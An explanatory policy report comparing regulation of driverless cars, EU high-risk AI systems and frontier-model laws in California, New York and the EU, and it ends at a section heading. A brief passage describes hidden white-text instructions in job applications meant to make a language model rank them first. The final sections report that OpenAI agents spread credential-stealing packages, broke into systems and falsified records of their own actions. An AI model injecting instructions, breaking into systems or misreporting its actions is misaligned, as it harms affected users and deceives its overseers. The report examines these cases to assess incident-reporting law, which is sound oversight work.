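On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and did not detect that she was under the car, so the taxi started to pull over, as it would after a minor crash. It dragged her about 20 feet and injured her severely. Pulling over was meant to reduce risk, but it caused much of the harm. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month to correct the software.

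Cruise met the DMV the day after the crash. According to the DMV, the company showed video only up to the first stop, and the agency did not receive the full footage until ten days later. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection. They knew about the dragging but did not mention it, and Cruise also left it out of its crash reports to NHTSA. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise later paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In November 2024, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service a month later.

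Until it received the full footage, the DMV could not properly judge whether the rest of the fleet should stay on the road. The cars had recorded what happened, but Cruise controlled the recording. A mandatory recorder with a standard interface would reduce the authority's dependence on the company, provided the authority reads the data itself instead of relying on a company presentation. The British Act addresses the same problem with criminal penalties for companies that withhold safety information or give false information.

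### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025, a bystander in Atlanta filmed a driverless taxi run by Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, driving around such a bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 such violations since the start of the school year. Most of the evidence came from cameras on its buses. In December, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles. The recall consisted of a software update that Waymo had already sent to the fleet in November.

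The recall shows how quickly a manufacturer can change every car once it accepts there is a fault. It also shows why someone has to test the repair, since the Austin district recorded further violations after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, opened its own inquiry in January 2026.

No child was hurt in the Austin violations, so counting injuries would not have revealed the fault. The UN rules are meant to catch such problems by having manufacturers monitor warning signs as well as crashes. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a test of two such signs to the UN working group, using recordings that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The signs were the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time to collision, which is that distance divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A 20-metre gap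 closing at 10 metres per second, for example, leaves two seconds. Distance separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883 and time to collision with 0.832. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0.883 means that the measure would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Neither measure would detect a car passing a stopped school bus on an empty road. Detecting that requires a specific check on traffic rules, which someone must first think to add.

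### Crash rates

Waymo publishes the most detailed comparison with human drivers. Kusano and colleagues, who work for the company, examined 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo reports a 91% reduction over 127 million miles up to September 2025. The human crash rates come mainly from police records in the cities where Waymo operates, and the analysis adjusts for where in each city the taxis drive.

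Waymo's authorship is a reason for caution, but outsiders can check part of the result because the company must report its crashes to NHTSA and publishes the data behind its comparison. The mileage figures, however, come only from Waymo. The reduction is large enough that moderate errors in the human benchmark would not reverse it. The result applies to Waymo's system in the cities where it operates and is not evidence about a competitor's car. Even at this mileage, deaths are too rare for a reliable comparison.

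The comparison also uses a slightly different benchmark from the UN rules, which set the standard of a competent and careful driver. Average crash rates include people who drive drunk, tired or while looking at a phone, so a system could beat the average and still crash more often than a competent and careful driver would. A 91% reduction makes this unlikely for serious crashes overall, but the difference may matter in particular situations, such as driving near school buses.

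### Why checking is easier here than for general-purpose AI

A self-driving car's operating domain limits the roads and conditions an assessor must cover, and the system can prevent the car from driving itself outside that domain. A chatbot's developer can also forbid certain uses, but those limits are harder to enforce because a user may disguise a forbidden request as a permitted one, while weather is difficult to disguise.

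Crashes are also easy to count. They happen at a known place and time, and police, insurers and hospitals record them independently of the manufacturer. By contrast, if a chatbot helps someone make a poison, the developer may never learn of it, and investigators may not know that a chatbot was involved. Mileage is a natural measure of exposure to risk, while the number of chatbot conversations is a poor one, because a million requests for recipes are little evidence of the risk from one request for a weapon.

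The third advantage is the human baseline, since billions of miles of human driving show roughly how much harm society already accepts on the road. No comparable record exists for a model that can write software, advise on medicine and run a computer for hours.

Some of these advantages may shrink as driving systems change. Older designs have separate components for detecting objects, predicting their movement and planning a route, so an investigator can check which one failed. Newer "end-to-end" systems use a single AI model for the whole task. In October 2026, Japan warned the UN working group that such systems make it harder to see how the car reached a decision, to reproduce a failure and to find the cause of an accident. It proposed considering specific requirements for them. An authority could still count an end-to-end car's crashes, but it would find it harder to tell whether a repair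 had removed the cause.

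## The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies a single set of requirements to high-risk systems that have little in common, whereas the rules for medical devices and vehicles each cover one kind of product. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device. It is also high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III, a list that includes biometric identification, credit scoring, student assessment and recruitment. Lawyers call the systems on this list "stand-alone".

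A company that sells software that ranks job applicants from their applications is the provider, and an employer that uses the software is the deployer. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. But the exemption never covers profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics, so the provider of the ranking software cannot use it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the duties for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027. No provider has had to complete the procedure yet, so there is no evidence of how well it works.

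### What the provider must build in

Article 9 requires a risk management system throughout the software's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, the software might mark down applicants with career gaps, which would disadvantage parents who took leave. The provider must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as an employer rejecting everyone below fiftieth place without opening their applications.

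Before sale, the provider must test the software against measures and thresholds that it set in advance. The Act does not supply the thresholds, and Article 9 requires only that they be appropriate to the system's purpose. Suppose the test set contains 1,000 men and 1,000 women with equal qualifications, and the software shortlists 300 of the men and 255 of the women. The women's rate is 85% of the men's. A provider that had set a minimum of 90% would fail its own test, while one that had set 80% would pass, and either could argue that its threshold was appropriate.

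Article 10 requires the provider to use training data that is relevant and sufficiently representative, and to check it for bias. To check for ethnic bias, the provider needs to know applicants' ethnic origin, which EU data protection law specially protects. Article 4a, new in 2026, allows the provider to use such information if other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. The provider must delete the information after correcting the bias, or when the retention period ends, if that comes first. This protects applicants, but an authority investigating two years later could read the test results without being able to repeat the test on the same data.

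The software must also keep automatic logs under Article 12, so that people can later identify risky situations and trace changes to the system. The Act lists minimum contents for the logs of remote biometric identification systems but not for those of recruitment software. The provider therefore decides whether to record, for example, each applicant's score, the software version, and any change the recruiter made to the ranking. If the log omits the recruiter's changes, nobody can tell afterwards whether a human overruled the software. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, so the logs may no longer exist if an applicant first suspects discrimination a year later.

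Article 14 requires human oversight by someone who can understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. A safe state is easier to define for a system that ranks job applications than for a driverless taxi, since the applications can return to the order in which they arrived. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but a recruiter with 800 applications and one afternoon will probably follow the ranking rather than intervene.

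Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must state the system's accuracy level in the instructions for use. Accuracy is harder to define for software that ranks job applicants than for software that detects a misplaced tube on an X-ray, because a ranking has no comparable correct answer. The provider could compare the software's rankings with those of experienced recruiters, but the recruiters may be biased. It could also use the later job performance of the people hired, but nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. Two providers could therefore both claim 90% accuracy but have measured different things.

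Robustness is easier to test. If the software uses a language model, an applicant might hide an instruction in white text on a white page, telling the model to rank their application first. A tester can submit hundreds of such applications and count how many move up the list.

Many providers will build on another company's model. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement under which the supplier gives the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act. The FDA's idea of a master file also deals with this reliance on another company's model, but the model's developer would inform the regulator instead of the provider. Under the Act, the two companies decide in their agreement whether the supplier must announce every update in advance.

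### Who assesses the system

The provider records all this in technical documentation, which must follow Annex IV. It describes the software's purpose and development, explains why the chosen performance measures are appropriate, and includes the risk management records and the plan for monitoring after sale. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years. Article 17 also requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data handling and corrections.

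Article 43(2) requires recruitment software to go through "internal control", the procedure in Annex VI. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, checks its own documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and registers the software in an EU database. No outsider examines the software before sale, so the CE marking represents only the provider's own judgement.

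Other systems may need a notified body:

| System | Assessment before sale | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment, credit, education and most other stand-alone uses | By the provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems | By the provider if it fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise by a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices | Under the product's own law, which may require a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
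| AI in machinery | Under machinery law, to which the Commission must add matching AI requirements | By 2 August 2028 |

The rules for vehicles and aircraft also remain in their own laws, which are due to incorporate the Act's requirements. For other products, manufacturers that may assess themselves by following harmonised standards can still do so, but only if they also apply harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements for the system.

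A notified body that assesses a biometric system has much more access than most auditors of frontier models do. Under Annex VII, it reviews the quality management system and the documentation, has access to the training and test data, and can run its own tests. If all of this is not enough to establish whether the system complies, it can examine the trained model itself. The Commission may extend this procedure to other stand-alone systems under Article 43(6), so recruitment software could face outside assessment without a new law.

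For now, outside checks on recruitment software begin after it is sold. National market surveillance authorities can demand its documentation and data and, as a last resort, its source code. If the provider built the software on its own general-purpose model, the European Commission's AI Office supervises it instead. The office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order access to the software.

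National bodies that enforce equality law may be the most likely to investigate a biased ranking. Since July 2026, Article 77 has directed them to request the provider's documents through the market surveillance authority, although they keep any direct powers they have under other laws. The authority must respond without undue delay, but the equality bodies still depend partly on its speed and staffing.

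### Turning the articles into checks

An authority that receives the documentation still has to decide what to look for. Buscemi and colleagues tried to give assessors a common list. They started with seven principles for trustworthy AI from an EU expert group and added four duties central to conformity assessment: quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. They divided these 11 requirements into 48 narrower ones and attached 66 checks. Most of the checks come from international standards, an auditors' manual and data protection law. Where these sources gave no technical procedure, they used scientific papers.

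Only 13 of the 66 checks are tests, and the rest are controls:

| Requirement | Checks | Tests among them |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 7 | 0 |
| Technical robustness and safety | 7 | 5 |
| Privacy and data governance | 9 | 1 |
| Transparency | 8 | 2 |
| Fairness | 5 | 2 |
| Social and environmental well-being | 3 | 1 |
| Accountability | 5 | 0 |
| Quality management | 4 | 0 |
| Risk management | 9 | 1 |
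| Technical documentation | 5 | 1 |
| Record-keeping | 4 | 0 |

Accountability and quality management are hard to test technically because they concern the company, and running a system doesn't show who is responsible for it. Human oversight and record-keeping are easier to test than the list suggests. An assessor could submit 100 invented job applications and check for 100 matching log entries, much as an authority can check a car's recorder by staging a collision. To test oversight, the assessor could plant obvious errors in a ranking, such as placing an experienced surgeon last for a surgical post, and count how many recruiters notice.

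Some of the 13 tests are also weaker than the label implies. For red teaming, the assessor checks whether testers have deliberately attacked the system. A company could satisfy that wording even if most of the attacks succeeded.

Buscemi and colleagues applied their list to software that Scania, a Swedish vehicle maker, is testing to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. The developers had run early models under heavy simulated traffic and tested the system with artificial intrusions. The software refers uncertain detections to a person for verification. Other entries describe work that the developers should do, such as watching for changes in network traffic after a firmware update. The study shows that the list can organise evidence about a real system, but it sets no pass marks, so an assessor would still have to decide how good that evidence must be.

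### Harmonised standards and notified bodies in late 2026

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail. The European Commission asks a recognised European standards organisation to write a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, a provider that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must start by assuming that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Providers may use another method, but they must justify it themselves.

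The first standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) reported in July that two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, had published it. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that EN 18286 became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published the reference to it.

EN 18286 gives rather little guidance on the ranking software itself. According to EVS, the Estonian standards body, it mainly supports Article 17, which covers the provider's procedures. The European Commission's request to the standards organisations describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, which concern the system itself. A provider can use EN 18286 to organise its testing and still not know how large a difference between men and women is acceptable. A separate draft standard,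 prEN 18228, covers risk management and is part of a broader suite in preparation. Even the finished suite may leave providers to set many thresholds themselves, because a standard for every sector can hardly specify the right number for each one.

The standards organisations may still determine how strict the Act is in practice, so it is important to know who influences them. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

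Notified bodies were behind schedule too. Authorities must specify which kinds of AI each body is competent to assess, but the EU adopted the list of codes for doing so only in July 2026. One code covers remote biometric identification, for example, and another covers emerging technologies, including AI agents. The same regulation temporarily allows bodies that already assess products such as medical devices to assess the AI in them, if they have passed certain checks of their competence and independence. The need for this arrangement suggests that few bodies were ready.

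According to the regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, the temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026. It would end in January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in products begin. The operative text only requires these bodies to apply for full designation by 28 January 2028, and does not make clear whether they can continue working while their applications are pending.

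Biometric systems have no such temporary arrangement. If the standards are not ready by December 2027, and the Commission has not issued common specifications as a substitute, every provider of a new biometric system will need a notified body to assess it. Late standards would therefore increase demand for assessors, who may be in short supply.

### Why the EU postponed the duties

The duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 and those for AI in products a year later. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed the duties by 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for AI in products. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Act will take full effect in 2028.

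The Commission proposed the change because, according to the recitals, standards and guidance were late and many member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act requires. The European Union concluded that keeping the original date could significantly increase compliance costs. Providers might, for instance, have had to design their own tests in 2026 and replace them once the standards appeared. The regulation is also meant to prevent national authorities from interpreting the same requirement differently.

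*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups have urged EU leaders to back full enforcement. The transitional rule in Article 111(2) supports their concern. A provider that sells its first copy of the ranking software in November 2027 can go on selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The postponement therefore gives companies 16 more months to bring exempt products to market. It also gives them a reason to avoid major improvements later, including to safety.

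The exemption has limits. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they never change. Software companies also revise their products often, which means many systems will lose the exemption within a few years. But to keep it, providers will have an incentive to describe each revision as minor.

The case for delay is stronger for systems that need a notified body than for recruitment software. A manufacturer cannot obtain an outside assessment if no qualified body exists. The provider of the ranking software assesses its own system, and Articles 9 to 15 have been public since 2024. It does not need a harmonised standard to compare how often its software shortlists men and women. However, nobody could have checked the result without working national authorities.

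The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, providers will have to demonstrate compliance without the presumption of conformity, unless the EU changes the law again.

### Monitoring, incidents and withdrawal

Once a high-risk AI system is on sale, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. The provider's technical documentation must include a plan for this monitoring. The Act originally called for a binding template for the plan, but the Commission now has to publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027. Publication on that date would give providers of stand-alone systems three months to use the template before their duties start.

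The provider depends on employers for much of the data. It can see the scores its software produces, but may not know whom the employer interviewed or hired, and many employers do not record applicants' ethnic origin. A useful plan would therefore specify what each employer reports, such as quarterly shortlisting rates for men and women, and how large a difference between those rates triggers an investigation.

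The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's current definitions. A "serious incident" includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It also includes a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the ranking software counts even if nobody is physically hurt. This definition is much broader than that of a reportable incident under California's SB 53. Under Article 73, the provider must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for the most serious disruptions of infrastructure.

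Unlike a crash, a discriminatory rejection is hard to recognise, because it looks like any other rejection. Employers must tell applicants that they use a high-risk AI system, and an affected applicant can request an explanation of its role in the decision. But one explanation will rarely show that the system treats a whole group unfairly, because that pattern appears only in data from many applicants, which the provider and the employers hold. A company that never compares results between groups may therefore never learn of an incident that it would have to report.

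Article 20 requires a provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall its system when it has reason to think the system does not comply. A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall covers copies that employers already have. The provider can disable the ranking software for every customer within minutes if it runs on the provider's servers, but if employers have installed it on their own computers, the provider must contact them and rely on them to stop using it. Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend use when they have reason to think the system presents a risk.

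### When a change requires a new assessment

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". In Osborne Clarke's text, Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

If the provider's documentation describes monthly retraining on new applications and the tests that each version must pass, an update that follows this plan does not require a new assessment. Replacing the underlying language model with one from another supplier probably requires one if the plan did not include the replacement and accuracy or fairness may change. Using the software to choose which employees to dismiss changes its purpose, so it requires a new assessment even if the code is unchanged.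 An employer that makes this change on its own becomes the provider under Article 25 and takes on the provider's duties.

For recruitment software, the rule resembles the FDA's change control plan, except that no outside body reviews the plan before sale. The provider writes the plan, assesses it, and later decides whether an update falls within it. An authority might not examine these decisions until years later, if at all.

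### When two systems count as the same

In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, the philosopher of technology Ferrario (2026) argues that an AI system remains the same system only while three things stay the same: its technical function, the requirements it must meet in its setting (such as accuracy and fairness), and how well it meets them.

Ferrario finds that the Act deals with change over time in much the same way. The conformity assessment establishes the system's purpose and requirements, monitoring tracks its performance, and a substantially modified system counts as a new AI system under recital 128. The Act does not specify how far performance may fall before the system counts as a new one.

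In one of Ferrario's examples, a hospital uses software to sort emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. Hospital engineers make further changes that the provider does not oversee. The provider insists it is still the same system because its accuracy is stable, while many clinicians want a full reassessment. On Ferrario's account, it is now a different system unless the provider planned for these changes. Under the Act, the provider could still argue that the changes did not affect compliance.

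The Act has no test for comparing stand-alone AI systems that exist at the same time, which Ferrario considers the larger gap. Suppose two resellers offer the ranking software under other names and with different screens, and an authority finds that the original discriminates against older women. The authority must then decide whether the correction has to extend to the resellers' versions. Similar disputes arise when a public buyer wants to know whether a more expensive version is a different product. Medical device law has a concept of equivalence for comparing two devices, though Ferrario considers it imprecise.

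Ferrario proposes treating two systems as the same under regulation if their purpose, requirements and current performance all match. This test could work for a buyer comparing two bids, but it is less suitable for deciding which systems a correction should cover. Two identical copies of the ranking software may perform differently because one employer hires nurses and the other hires engineers. The test would then treat them as different systems, even though a fault in the shared model would affect both. Knowing whether the products share a model and training data would be more useful for that decision.

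Ferrario also suggests combining accuracy, fairness, safety and other measures into one overall level, and reassessing the system when it drops to a lower level. This would avoid reassessment after every small fluctuation, but it could also allow a temporary decline in one measure if the others remained high. Good average accuracy might then hide worse treatment of one group of applicants. Setting a separate minimum for each measure, like the X-ray reader's pass marks, would prevent this.

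The postponement has made it more urgent to settle when two versions of an AI system count as the same. Under Article 111(2), new copies remain exempt only if they are of the same "type and model" as one sold before the deadline, but that phrase fits physical products such as lifts better than software. For example, a provider of software that ranks job applicants might adjust it for each employer by training it on that employer's past hiring decisions. A version adapted for a new customer in 2028 is exempt from the high-risk requirements if it counts as the same model, but if it counts as a new one, the provider must complete the whole assessment before selling it.

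## Safety frameworks written by developers: California, New York and the EU code

The EU's rules for high-risk AI list what a provider must build in but let the provider choose many of the thresholds. Laws on frontier models leave even more to the developer, which writes and publishes its own safety rules in a document called a frontier AI framework and faces penalties for breaking them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of a consensus on this approach and lists laws and bills in California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts.

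Legislators had practical reasons to let developers write their own safety frameworks. Developers know more about their models than any state agency does, and the major ones had already published frameworks voluntarily. A law that requires a company to follow its framework gives the state grounds to act when the company doesn't.

The drawback is that the most careful promise is the easiest to break. Suppose one developer promises to release a model with dangerous knowledge of biology only if its filter blocks 99% of test requests for help with weapons, while a second promises only to apply suitable safeguards. If both release models whose filters block 97%, the first has broken its framework and may owe a penalty. The second probably has not broken its framework, although the filters work equally well.

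### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. Outsiders usually have to estimate how much computing a company used. When the state's Department of Technology reviews these definitions each year, it must therefore consider whether anyone besides the developer can verify which companies and models they cover.

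The framework covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that encourages one person's suicide is outside this definition, though California's companion chatbot laws may apply.

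A large developer's framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters. They include the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the developer applies at those thresholds, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

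SB 53 sets no minimum for any of these. A developer that hires no outside assessors can apparently comply by explaining its position. A developer must follow its framework and review it at least once a year, but may weaken the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore lower a standard that its next model would fail, release the model, and give its reasons up to 30 days after the change.

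A second document, the transparency report, is due when the developer releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must state basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years. The duty begins when the developer makes the model available to third parties for use, so a model used only by the developer's own staff needs no report.

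For those models, a large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, published with a set of proposed amendments to SB 53, points out that the developer only has to summarise the assessments it chooses to conduct, so it can limit what the state learns by assessing internal risks less thoroughly.

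Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report needs only a date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. The developer may send more information later. The public will see only anonymised totals, in annual reports that start in 2027.

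SB 53 also protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Developers may not punish them or use a contract to silence them, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates on their investigation. In court, once an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

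These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who notices a dangerous fault must rely on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had sought.

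Other amendments reduced what the state can learn or punish. Legislators limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made assessments of internal use confidential, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. An earlier version, which the committee analysed in July 2025, would have required annual third-party audits from 2030.

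Only the attorney general can seek the penalty. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. SB 53 gives no agency a specific power to test a model or inspect a developer's records to see whether it follows its framework, so the evidence of compliance is mainly the company's own documents. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements in those documents, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

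### New York's changes

New York's RAISE Act, as amended after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, has much the same structure as California's law and the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's, so there is no evidence yet of its effects.

New York's law differs from California's mainly in its deadline for reporting incidents, which will be 72 hours instead of 15 days. New York is also setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee frontier developers and publish annual reports. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The shorter deadline helps only if the developer notices the event and accepts that it meets the definition of a reportable incident.

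### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, is in this class. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a provider can do this. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act.

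Signatories to the EU code write a framework, as developers do in California, but the code specifies more of what the framework must contain. Signatories must consider at least four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they must define measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's current level.

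For example, a developer might put a model in the first tier for cyberattacks if it can exploit known faults in poorly protected computers, and in the second if it can find and exploit unknown faults in a well-protected network without human help. The developer would then test the model, allow a safety margin for errors in the tests, and apply the safeguards it has set for that tier. If it judges the remaining risk unacceptable, it must not release the model until it has reduced the risk. The developer still decides where each tier begins and how much risk it will accept.

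The signatory must give the European Commission's AI Office a model report by the time it puts the model on the market. The report describes the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. A company that acts in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it submits an interim version on time. The company does not need the AI Office's approval, so it can start selling the model before anyone there has read the report.

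The public sees less under the EU code than in California. Signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. But the EU's AI Office receives much more information than the California Office of Emergency Services does.

The code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model before release, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company searched early and could not find qualified evaluators. The second exception allows for the shortage of qualified evaluators, but the company largely controls how attractive the work is, including how much access and time it offers.

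After release, signatories must monitor the model and give a suitable number of independent researchers free access to its most capable version. Researchers should also receive the model's written reasoning, if it produces any, and a version with the fewest safeguards. The version with the fewest safeguards helps them find out what the model could do if someone removed its filters. A signatory must normally update the report on its most capable models at least every six months.

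Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the EU code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still meet the AI Act's duties, but it has not agreed to the code's deadlines or rules on outside evaluation.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
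| Who receives the framework | The public | The public | The AI Office; summaries for the public where necessary |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
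| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025; enforcement in August 2026 |

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office. It can demand documents, request access to source code, and test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and it can impose fines, which for a company with €10 billion in turnover could reach €300 million.

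There is little sign so far that the office has used these powers. The Institute for Law & AI describes an incident report that OpenAI made to the office, but no formal evaluation, order or fine. The Commission has said it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the code, and that signatories can count on "increased trust".

### Incidents that may not have been reportable

OpenAI's AI agents caused several incidents in 2026. In May they flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. In June they breached an Australian government health portal, and in July they broke into Hugging Face. Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that California officials said the July break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan,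 who leads the Assembly's privacy committee, considered it unclear whether any of the past year's incidents met the threshold, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

The disagreement is easier to follow when the July break-in is set against the four kinds of event that SB 53 makes reportable:

| Event | Condition | Did the July break-in qualify? |
|---|---|---|
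| Theft of model weights, or unauthorised access or changes to them | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No known harm on this scale |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Not in a test designed to elicit this behaviour; shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

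According to the Institute for Law & AI, some of the agents falsified the records of their own actions. This could count as deceiving the developer, but it happened during a test of hacking ability, and it is debatable whether OpenAI designed that test to elicit deception against itself. The behaviour would also have to show a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, which the law leaves to the developer to judge in the first instance. The state's position is therefore strong on the first three kinds of event and weaker on the fourth.

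SB 53 also may not have covered the internal model chiefly responsible. OpenAI has not disclosed whether that model was trained with more than 10^26 operations. If it wasn't, it was not a frontier model under the law, however capable it was at hacking.

European law was unclear for different reasons. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" was written for finished AI systems. Only the part about serious harm to property plausibly fits the break-in, and "property" there seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the code, which do not bind companies or courts, extend the duty to serious cybersecurity breaches. The Institute for Law & AI argues that this includes attacks by a model as well as attacks on one.

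The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, and OpenAI said it did not intend to release the internal model. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, went on sale on 9 July, during the incident. The Act covers models that lead to an incident "directly or indirectly", so Sol's part in the break-in probably meant that OpenAI had to report the whole incident.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI sent the office nothing about RubyGems and has not disclosed whether it sent anything about the Australian portal. A regulator that learns of one event but not of a similar one two months earlier can't tell how often such events happen. The EU may share reports with American regulators, so California could in principle learn of an incident that its own law doesn't require developers to report.

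### Proposed repairs to incident reporting

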